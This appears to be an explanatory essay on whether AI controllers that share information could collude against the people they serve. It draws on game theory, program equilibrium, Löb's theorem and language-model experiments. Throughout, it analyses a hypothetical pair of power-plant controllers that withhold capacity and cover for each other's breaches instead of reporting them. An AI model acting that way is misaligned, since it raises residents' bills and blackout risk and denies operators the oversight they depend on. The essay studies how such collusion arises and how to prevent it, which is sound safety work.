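# Whether AI controllers that share information could be kept from predicting one another and colluding against people

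## Controllers, collusion and the kinds of information they may share

AI systems collude when they cooperate in ways people do not want. The subject is young because until recently few AI systems acted on their own, and fewer dealt with each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted that groups of AI agents already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to military commanders. They expected such groups to move into energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure.

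A controller is an AI system that makes decisions and acts on people's behalf to run some process. Several controllers may each run part of one process, such as a power network, a market or a fleet of vehicles, and they usually do it better if they share information. For example, a controller that dispatches half of a delivery fleet needs some idea of where the other half is going. Useful coordination is joint action that serves the people the controllers act for.

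The same information may also let controllers predict one another and settle on conduct that benefits them at people's expense. Competition authorities face a similar problem with firms. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) describes a balance between the risk that permissive rules on what firms may tell each other can facilitate cartels and the risk that overly strict rules can discourage legitimate collaboration and make markets less efficient. Human institutions have developed defences against collusion over centuries, as Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid observe in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), but it remains unclear how to adapt those defences to AI systems.

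### What counts as collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The paper defines collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems".

In older definitions from law and economics, collusion generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, usually in breach of some law, rule or ethical standard. Much of this fits AI badly, because it is hard to ascribe an intent to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what such algorithms do. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops both secrecy and intent from its mathematical definition, on the grounds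 that the harm is the same without them. Under this definition, one joint way of acting is collusive relative to another if every colluder does better and every victim does worse under the first.

That definition needs one change for controllers. Foxabbott and colleagues count the victims among the players of the game, but the people who depend on a power network are not players in a game with its controllers. Collusion between controllers is therefore cooperation that serves the controllers' own goals and harms the people they act for.

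The phrase "by their own goals" is open to dispute. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that nobody knows whether language models have coherent goals, and that an outside party such as the platform's operator should decide which actions count as harmful. They point to the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The attack harmed Hugging Face, though it left no agent worse off and none obviously better off. Their objection seems right for detecting collusion, since an auditor can see actions but not goals. But whether a given piece of information would make collusion worthwhile for a controller depends on what the controller gains, which cannot be judged without assuming some goals. The gains in the example below are therefore assumptions, which nobody has measured in a real system.

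Rose and colleagues also require that the colluders communicate; without that, they say, agents merely coordinate or cooperate. Hammond and colleagues instead use communication to distinguish two kinds of collusion. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate with each other and tacit if they do not, as when firms watch and match each other's prices without speaking. Rose and colleagues, however, count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so their definition still covers most of what Hammond and colleagues call tacit collusion.

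Two controllers built from the same model might act alike without communicating or observing each other. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through a message, which is one reason they expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur for AI. The absence of a message would make little difference to the people harmed, so the definition of collusion used for controllers does not require one.

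Markets are the standard example of a setting for collusion because people want the parties in them to compete. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among agents with a shared task, notes that most work on collusion concerns either competitive markets or abstract games. The operators of a power network, however, want its controllers to cooperate on nearly everything, so any collusion would occur among controllers that are meant to work together.

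### An invented example: two controllers and a region's power plants

Suppose two controllers, A and B, each run half of the power plants in a region. This invented example is used throughout to try out the arguments.

The human operators have given the controllers two duties. The first is to exchange demand data, so that the plants together produce what the region uses. If A expects a cold evening in the northern towns and B does not know, B may shut down plants the region is about to need. The second is to report each other's breaches of the operating rules to the operators, who cannot watch every plant themselves.

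Suppose further that training has given each controller the unintended goal of limiting wear on its own plants, so each sometimes holds back capacity that the operators have asked for. This raises people's bills and the risk of blackouts. Such behavior is plausible, since regulators of wholesale electricity markets already screen bids for coordinated withholding of capacity, as Idowu and colleagues report. The operators step in if either controller reports the other; otherwise, both continue to hold back capacity.

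The two controllers are colluding when both stay silent, but their exchange of demand data is useful coordination. They do both, possibly over the same data link and in the same minute. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing collusion from coordination the boundary problem and list it among the field's open difficulties.

### Four things that "sharing information" can mean

A and B might share facts about the world, such as expected demand, the weather, fuel prices and which lines are down for repair. Hammond and colleagues stress that differences in such knowledge can keep agents from working together even when they have exactly the same goal. People usually have this sort of information in mind when they connect controllers.

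Controllers might share their past actions. The degree of monitoring between A and B is how much A can observe of what B has done. Rose and colleagues point out that "monitoring" has two meanings. In game theory, it means what the players can see of each other's play, and in computer security, it means what an outside watcher can see of the players. Here "monitoring" has the first meaning, and "oversight" refers to the second. The operators' plan requires some monitoring, since a controller that saw nothing of its partner's conduct would have nothing to report.

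Controllers might know each other's decision procedures. A decision procedure is whatever turns a controller's inputs into its actions, such as source code or a model's weights (the numbers set by training). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to company bylaws and national constitutions. The transparency between controllers is how much one knows about another's decision procedure, and it comes in degrees. Controller A might have B's complete weights, be able only to question B and see its answers, or know only that both come from the same family of models.

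A record of B's past actions provides different information from its decision procedure, though the two are easily confused. A year's log of B's actions doesn't show what B would do in a situation that never arose. B's weights in principle determine what it would do in any situation, but they don't record what it has done. Duclaux and colleagues similarly point out that a program may behave one way on every input that others have tried and another way on the rest, so good behaviour on tests supports a prediction only where the real inputs look just like the tests.

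Finally, A and B might have a channel for messages, which can carry any of the other three kinds of information as well as proposals and promises. But restricting communication also hinders legitimate cooperation on shared tasks, as Idowu and colleagues say.

When people speak of AI systems with "full information about one another", they mean information about past actions and decision procedures, not facts about the world or a communication channel. Two controllers could have each other's complete code and logs but no way to exchange messages. Controllers could also discuss tomorrow's demand without knowing how the other makes decisions. In practice, one kind of information can reveal another. If B knows the total demand and its own output, and there was no blackout, it can work out roughly what A produced.

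### The reporting choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Each controller must decide whether to report its partner's breaches. Its decision depends on what it would gain by reporting or staying silent, which the operators can influence. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, and Idowu and colleagues describe how a similar offer to AI agents would tempt each of them to report even when they would do better jointly by staying silent. Assume that A and B's operators have made such an offer, and that each controller chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

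The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the example, a controller "cooperates" by staying silent and "defects" by reporting. A controller that cooperates is therefore working with the other controller against the people it works for. The payoffs below measure how well each controller does by its own goals, and are the ones Duclaux and colleagues use in their experiments.

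| A's choice | B's choice | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | What the operators learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent (cooperate) | silent (cooperate) | 2 | 2 | nothing |
| silent (cooperate) | report (defect) | -1 | 3 | A's breaches |
| report (defect) | silent (cooperate) | 3 | -1 | B's breaches |
| report (defect) | report (defect) | 0 | 0 | both sets of breaches |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 by reporting and 2 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 0 by reporting and -1 by staying silent. Reporting is better for A by 1 whatever B does, which means that it strictly dominates silence. The same is true for B.

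The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In this equilibrium both controllers report and get 0 each, and one that switched to silence would drop to -1. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either controller could rise from 2 to 3 by reporting. Both would still prefer mutual silence, which would give them 2 each.

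The textbook analysis predicts that both controllers report and the collusion never starts, which is excellent news for the operators. Real agents may not behave this way. Duclaux and colleagues cite accounts of the Hugging Face incident in which agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looked irrational for each agent individually. The argument also has a gap, because it compares A's two options while holding B's choice fixed, and information that A and B have about each other can make B's choice depend on A's.

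### Why people's losses are missing from the payoffs

A blackout caused by the breaches would not change either payoff column, because a payoff measures how well an outcome serves one player's goals. In the example, each controller's goals concern the wear on its plant and what the operators do to the controller. The case is dangerous because it assumes that the controllers care too little, or not at all, about the region's residents. Any concern for the residents would lower a controller's payoff from silence when they were harmed, and with enough concern the two controllers would no longer prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting.

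In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give an example that separates people's interests from the players' in the same way, but here people are harmed because the agents fail to cooperate. Two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two choices. Humanity wants the quality high but, as they put it, "we are not a player in the game". Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 in a tie. Both would earn 9 if they chose 7. Yet each gains by going just below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where they earn 2 each and people get nothing.

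People want the agents to cooperate in that game but not in the reporting game. The controllers' payoffs alone are not enough to tell which case applies. The difference matters because much of the relevant theory comes from researchers looking for ways to bring about cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that this is their perspective, and add that researchers could ask many of the same questions in order to prevent cooperation. A result they welcome because it helps agents cooperate may be bad for the operators of a power network.

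### How much responsiveness silence needs

The payoffs have a convenient structure. A partner's silence is worth 3 to a controller, whatever the controller does itself, and its own silence costs it 1, whatever the partner does. All four outcomes in the table fit: 3 - 1 = 2 when both are silent, 3 for a lone reporter, -1 for a lone silent controller and 0 when both report. So if a controller stays silent with probability p and its partner with probability q, the controller earns on average

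3q - p.

The formula holds even if the two choices are correlated, because each contributes its own separate amount.

If q stays put whatever the controller does, the best p is 0, which is the dominance argument again. Now let q move. Say the partner stays silent with probability q₀ if the controller reports and with probability q₁ if it stays silent. Reporting earns 3q₀ and silence earns 3q₁ - 1. Silence does at least as well when 3(q₁ - q₀) ≥ 1, that is, when

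q₁ - q₀ ≥ 1/3.

The difference q₁ - q₀ is the partner's responsiveness, or how much one controller's choice to cooperate raises the probability that the other cooperates. Colluding has a higher expected payoff than reporting if this difference is above one third, and the same payoff if it is exactly one third. For instance, if silence raises the partner's chance of silence from 40% to 60%, its expected payoff is 0.8, against 1.2 for reporting, so the controller does better to report. If silence raises that chance from 40% to 90%, its expected payoff is 1.7, so the controller does better to stay silent.

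Whether a controller gains by staying silent depends only on how much more likely its partner is to stay silent if the controller stays silent than if it reports. A controller that is 95% sure its partner will stay silent, whatever the controller does, still earns 1 more by reporting. Predicting a partner's choice, however accurately, is therefore not enough for collusion unless that choice varies with the controller's own.

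The one-third test depends on the example's payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, gives the same threshold because it only adds 1 to every payoff. But if a lone report in the original example earned 4 instead of 3, and the partner would have stayed silent 30% of the time anyway, silence would have to raise that chance by about 43 percentage points to be the better choice. Operators could therefore make collusion harder by raising the reward for reports, without changing what the controllers know.

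Restricting information acts on the other side of the inequality by keeping responsiveness low. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss several ways cooperation can arise in such a game, three of which depend on what the players know about each other. If the game repeats and each controller sees what the other did, a controller that reports its partner can be reported in return in a later round. If the two are near-copies, one's choice is evidence of the other's. If each can read the other's code, a controller can stay silent on the condition that its partner does too. This makes possible a program equilibrium, a pair of programs from which neither side gains by switching to another.

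## Cooperation between controllers that can read each other's code

Suppose A and B each hand the choice between silence and reporting to a program, and each program receives the other's source code as input. The payoffs are the same as before, but if A switches to another program, B's program can read the new one and may act differently. The argument that reporting is always better therefore no longer applies. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for stable pairs of such programs.

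### A program that cooperates only with its exact copy

The simplest program of this kind stays silent if its partner's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise reports. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), and trace it to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, who each described such a program before Tennenholtz did.

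If A and B both run CliqueBot, both stay silent and earn 2. If A switches to any other program, B's program finds a mismatch and reports, so A gets 0 if its new program reports and -1 if it stays silent. Either controller would therefore lose by switching alone, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. In terms of the one-third test, a controller that swaps CliqueBot for a program that always reports lowers the probability that its partner stays silent from 1 to 0, so responsiveness is at its maximum. The controllers can sustain this outcome without messages, promises or a second round.

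But CliqueBot checks only the other program's text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with an irrelevant change, such as a comment, which the computer ignores. The original and the altered copy contain the same instructions, yet they report each other, and both controllers get 0 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance.

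Real controllers would rarely pass the test. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that AI systems with different jobs may need quite different code, and A's code would presumably refer to different power plants from B's. Operators who feared only CliqueBot could defeat it by adding a different comment to each controller's program.

### Cooperation on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its partner will do, however the partner's code is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because any program's text can be encoded as a number.

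FairBot as first defined may search forever. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that stops after checking every possible proof of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

If the axioms prove only true statements, neither program ever stays silent while its partner reports. It is much harder to see what happens when the two meet, because each stays silent only if it can prove that the other will. Each proof search therefore seems to depend on the other without end. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do. About 95% guessed that the searches would end without a proof and that both programs would report.

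Both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. The quoted statement amounts to a claim that the system's own proofs of X can be trusted, and Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove this claim only for those X that it can prove anyway.

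Let *a* be the statement that A's program stays silent when it meets B's, and *b* the statement that B's stays silent when it meets A's. Barasz and colleagues' proof runs as follows.

1. A's program stays silent if there is a proof of *b*, and B's stays silent if there is a proof of *a*. The formal system can establish both facts from the code.
2. So if there are proofs of both *a* and *b*, then *a* and *b* are both true.
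3. A proof of the combined statement "*a* and *b*" supplies a proof of each half.
4. So if there is a proof of "*a* and *b*", then "*a* and *b*" is true. Mutual silence would be a self-fulfilling prophecy.
5. Step 4 is exactly what Löb's theorem requires, with "*a* and *b*" as X. The system can therefore prove "*a* and *b*".
6. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both stay silent.

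The argument depends on step 5, and Critch and colleagues explain how that step avoids circularity. Logicians can construct a sentence, L, that reads: "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs stay silent." Suppose there were a proof of L. The system could check that proof, so it could also prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this would give a proof that both programs stay silent, and by step 4 they would do so. So if there is a proof of L, both programs stay silent, which is exactly L. This argument is therefore a proof of L, and since L has a proof, both programs stay silent, without either having to retrace the other's reasoning about its own reasoning.

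Two DUPOCs are also in equilibrium. If A switched to a program that reports B, B's program could find no proof that A would stay silent. It would therefore report A, and A would get 0 instead of 2.

This form of cooperation is much less fragile than CliqueBot's. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they used different sets of axioms. An extra comment in A's code would make no difference as long as B's program could still prove what A's program does. The result doesn't require certainty either. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability q once it has proved that its partner cooperates with at least that probability. With q at 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

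FairBot earns 2 against a partner that always stays silent, although it could earn 3 by reporting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the partner would report a program that always reports before it stays silent. PrudentBot stays silent with a copy of itself and with FairBot, but reports a partner that is silent with everyone.

### Proofs that lead both programs to defect

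Critch and colleagues also study a program with the opposite default. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", stays silent unless it can prove that its partner will report. Two CUPODs with a large enough k report each other, even though CUPOD's default makes it look like the friendlier program. The argument is the same as the one above, with "reports" in place of "stays silent". Mutual reporting would be true if there were a proof of it, so there is a proof of it. The outcome therefore depends on which action a proof triggers.

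Another of their programs is designed to pre-empt exploitation by defecting if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its partner's defection. When it is paired with a copy of itself or with CUPOD, both programs defect.

Even specialists can misjudge such cases. Critch and colleagues' paper lists mutual cooperation as the easy answer to what the pre-emptive program does with a partner that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues use Löb's theorem again to show that the program defects. Since the partner never defects, "if I cooperate, my partner defects" can be true only if the program defects, so the statement amounts to "I will defect". The program defects if it finds a proof of this statement, so a proof would make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

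Duclaux and colleagues also settle how DUPOC and CUPOD act toward each other, which the earlier paper had left open. CUPOD is DUPOC with the two actions swapped throughout. In the proof system they use, swapping the actions in any proof gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate with a partner that defects, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. In the reporting game, DUPOC would report and get 3, while CUPOD would stay silent and get -1. For some other pairs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, so complete knowledge of two programs doesn't guarantee that anyone, including the programs, can predict what they will do.

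Hiding code to prevent collusion would have the opposite effect on two CUPODs. They report if they can read each other's code, but otherwise they find no proof and stay silent. Critch and colleagues give a similar warning about human institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other. However, the CUPODs' silence is not an equilibrium, because either controller would earn 3 instead of 2 by switching to a program that always reports. Controllers that pursued their goals competently would be unlikely to keep using CUPOD.

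### Running the partner's program

A program could also predict its partner's action by running the partner's code. But if both programs do this, A's runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this loop. With a small probability e, it cooperates without examining its partner's code. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the resulting action.

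When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every program has a probability e of ending the chain. At e = 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average. The last program stays silent and each earlier one copies the program after it, so both controllers stay silent.

Suppose B uses this program with e = 0.1. If A always reports, B's program stays silent one time in ten, when it does not look, and reports the rest of the time. A earns 3 when B stays silent and 0 when B reports, for an average of 0.3. If A always stays silent, B does too, and A earns 2.

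For any e, a constant reporter gets 3e on average, so silence is better when 3e is less than 2, that is, when e is below two thirds. The one-third test gives the same answer. By staying silent, A raises the probability of B's silence from e to 1, so responsiveness is 1 - e, which exceeds one third when e is below two thirds.

A cannot do better by mixing the two actions either. If its program stays silent with probability p, B's stays silent with probability e + (1 - e)p, and A earns

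3(e + (1 - e)p) - p = 3e + (2 - 3e)p.

As long as e is below two thirds, this is highest at p = 1, so if both controllers use Oesterheld's program with a small e, neither gains by switching. The random start does leave a controller somewhat open to exploitation. At e = 0.1, B loses 0.1 on average against a partner that always reports.

Simulation becomes harder with more than two controllers. With three, each program has two others to simulate, so each run starts 2 - 2e more runs on average. If e is below one half, that average is above one, and the number of simulations tends to grow without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which lets each program control how deep the simulations below it go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation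 cannot sustain every outcome that other kinds of program can.

Operators would gain little here by withholding those numbers. Cooper and colleagues show that programs don't need them in games where each player's choice adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff. The reporting game is one of these, and a version with more controllers could easily be one too.

### Many stable outcomes, including mutual reporting

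A "folk theorem" in game theory describes the full range of payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved one for programs that read each other's code. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is sustainable if and only if some combination of the players' strategies produces it and each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

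In the reporting game, the worst B can do to A is to report, and A's best response is to report too, which gives it 0. A and B can therefore sustain any achievable pair of payoffs in which neither gets less than 0. For example, they can both stay silent and get 2 each. They can also sustain a lopsided arrangement in which B always stays silent and A stays silent only half the time, which gives A 2.5 and B 0.5. B would accept this if A's program responded to any departure from it by reporting.

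In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a related result, "A commitment folk theorem". Critch and colleagues say the four were thinking mainly of human institutions that commit themselves in price competition or by legal contract. The players in the 2010 paper have "commitment devices" rather than programs, and these devices can respond to one another. Players may choose a device at random and decide whether to let others read it.

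A shop that promises to match any competitor's lower price makes a conditional commitment. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by cutting prices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that in some models such promises make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, whatever the others do. Each seller only needs to know what the others have committed to.

Mutual reporting also remains stable. If both controllers run programs that ignore their input and always report, neither gains by switching, because changing its own program won't change what the other does. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium in fixed actions in the original game survives when programs can read each other. Predicting each other therefore lets A and B collude but doesn't ensure that they will.

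Duclaux and colleagues used the payoffs of the reporting game to work out the equilibria among eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, everybody cooperates and earns 2. In the second, everybody defects and earns 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which players choose among three of the programs at random, both cooperate about 61% of the time, and each earns 1.5.

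The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With a different library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

This is the most worrying result in the theory for operators, because it suggests that rewarding success could lead controllers towards collusion. But the result depends on which programs the researchers chose to include, since DUPOC appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found among the eight. Nobody knows whether training would produce anything like DUPOC in a real controller.

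### Whether this applies to neural networks

These results may not carry over to modern controllers, because all these programs are short and people wrote them to be analysed. A modern controller would more likely be a neural network with billions of weights. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that with such a network it may be "difficult or impossible to prove things about its output". Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They note that it is artificial to assume the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, and that the computations may be intractably long.

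Critch and colleagues respond to the worry about computation by noting that their theorem does not depend on the order in which a program tries candidate proofs. If both programs started with the known proof of their own cooperation, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Finding proofs has also become easier. Duclaux and colleagues verified their outcomes in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Yet those proofs concern programs of a few lines each, and the researchers say that running the search itself is impractical even for these. Faster proof search also doesn't help much with neural networks if nobody can state precisely what a network will do, let alone prove it.

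Critch and colleagues also argue that agents might not need formal proofs. They say the theorem requires the general abilities to represent numbers and computable functions, to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and to reason about such derivations and the effort they take. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. This is plausible but still a conjecture, and they leave defining "belief" in this general sense to later work. Unlike a proof, a language model's confident guess that its partner will stay silent might not have the self-fulfilling property on which the theorem depends.

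Simulation is a better answer to the objection, because a controller can run a network without understanding it. But to simulate B's choice, A would need B's weights, enough computing power to run them and the inputs B has at the time. The operators hold these, and A would not normally have them unless somebody provided them. Some cases may require less. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" could be prompts that people write and language models interpret, so two controllers built on the same model might need to exchange only their prompts. Controllers may also be able to act on partial knowledge of each other, or just on the fact that they are similar.

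The theory does not explain where a colluding program would come from. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the usual analysis treats the designers as the players and doesn't cover how an agent itself should learn or reason. A and B's operators want the controllers to report each other, so they would never install FairBot. For the controllers to collude this way, training would have to have produced a similar disposition by accident, or the controllers would have to be able to change their own decision procedures or hand the decision to a program they had written. Critch and colleagues expect such changes to be possible for software that can repair itself. Controllers that can write code could at least produce a short, readable program, but the partner would still have to know that this program actually determined what the controller did.

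### Experiments with language models

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) provides some evidence on that last possibility. The researchers first tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. The models read 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to say whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the programs' revealing names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string.

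The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. The task is also much easier than the one A and B face, because a partner that always cooperates does not react to anything. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether models could handle two programs that each depend on the other.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted a program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent saw the opponent's last one and the results so far. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

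The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection based on the opponent's past actions. The agents still adapted to each other between stages. After the first stage, only 9.9% of the programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread in a large population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

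The experiment shows that language models can write programs that take account of each other. It is weak evidence for collusion through program equilibrium, because the agents also saw past play, and their programs came to rely on that history more than on each other's code. The games also included no outside party who could be harmed, and the researchers leave collusion by two agents against a third to future work. They also mention an earlier study by Adrian Hutter (2020), in which agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge on cooperation even though they could see each other's decision procedures.

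## Prediction from resemblance, without reading code or exchanging messages

A controller that cannot read its partner's code may still be able to predict what the partner will do if the two are alike. If A and B are copies of one language model, A can work out what it would do in B's position, and B will probably do that. The resemblance can also be looser. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents may share a design, run on the same underlying model, or behave alike because their models learned from overlapping data. Users tend to choose from the few most capable models, so agents that meet often belong to the same family.

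### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Suppose A and B are exact copies with the same instructions, and both know it. Any reasoning that leads A to report will lead B to report too, and the same goes for silence. A can expect 2 if it stays silent and 0 if it reports, so it stays silent. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. An agent following evidential decision theory treats its choice as evidence about the world, including what its copy will do, while an agent following causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes. A's silence doesn't cause B's silence, so a causal reasoner reports even against an exact copy. The dispute is old because the dilemma against a copy closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act on a prediction someone has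 already made about you.

Evidential and causal reasoners can reach different answers on the one-third test. Suppose that with probability b, B does whatever A does, and that otherwise B chooses independently of A. If A reasons evidentially, it treats its own silence as raising the chance of B's silence by b, so it stays silent if b is at least one third. If A and B are equally likely to stay silent overall, b is also the ordinary correlation between their choices. If A reasons causally, it assumes its silence has no effect on B, so it reports whatever the correlation.

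Two controllers can agree often even when their choices are uncorrelated. If each independently reports 95% of the time, they make the same choice about 90% of the time, but the correlation between their choices is zero. If each instead stays silent half the time and they agree two thirds of the time, the correlation is one third. A test showing that two models usually give the same answers therefore does not show that one model's choice is good evidence of the other's.

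### How current models reason about similar partners

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

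The other three behaved differently. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in seven cases out of ten, but never at higher scores. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as a causal reasoner would.

The models that cooperated mostly did so because they expected to gain. When the researchers had another model classify the written reasoning, each model's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, and concern for the joint payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Operators would have to worry about this disposition because it could lead a self-interested controller to stay silent.

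Models that treated the score as a probability still had to decide what a partner would do when it did not act as they did. Most assumed it would defect, and a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. In the reporting game, silence is worthwhile at a score of one third or higher under the first assumption, but only at two thirds or higher under the second.

More capable models may lean further towards evidential reasoning. Kundu and colleagues quote an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that found this pattern. But their results suggest that some models simply react to being told they are similar. In one condition, the similarity score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone plays. Only two of the five models tested recognised the score as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. The researchers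 warn that such behaviour may disappear if later models examine the basis of a score more critically.

### Programs that see only how alike they are

Resemblance can support cooperation even between causal reasoners if each chooses a program in advance and the programs can detect how similar they are. Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study programs that receive a single number measuring how different they are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might notice that they came from the same code base.

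One of their examples adds 1 to each payoff in the reporting game. Each program has a threshold and stays silent if the difference it sees is at most that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always stay silent.

Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can sometimes report. The gap is now 0.1, so A stays silent only when the error is at most 0.8, which is 80% of the time. B's threshold is still 1, but B also sees the gap and now stays silent 90% of the time. Under the reporting game's payoffs, A earns 3 × 0.9 - 0.8 = 1.9, down from 2. B cuts its silence by one percentage point for every two that A cuts, so responsiveness is one half, which is above one third.

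Neither side gains by changing its threshold alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Mutual reporting is also an equilibrium if both thresholds are zero or lower.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, programs can sustain every cooperative outcome they could by reading each other's full code. The measure can be a single yes or no. They also prove that if the measure meets certain conditions, such as treating the two players alike and rating copies as most similar, the best equilibrium in games like this one gives both players the same payoff. A similarity score may therefore leave controllers with less to agree on than full transparency, which also allows arrangements that favor one player.

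The similarity score has to reflect what the programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change its action without changing what its partner sees, the stable outcomes in fixed programs are exactly those of the original game, which in the reporting game means mutual reporting. A score based on a personality test, for example, would not keep two controllers that understood this from reporting each other, because either could keep its score and report anyway.

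Ordinary training does not seem to reach these equilibria easily. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma, in which they could cooperate to varying degrees. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from a random start, they generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against randomly generated opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about -2.8, compared with -1 for full cooperation and -5 for mutual defection.

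Cooperating with similar partners benefits a network only if its partner already does the same, so one trained from scratch gains little by learning to do so. This is fairly reassuring about controllers trained from scratch, but less so about controllers built on language models. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, six of the nine models already cooperated with partners they believed to be similar, without special training for the game.

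### Focal points

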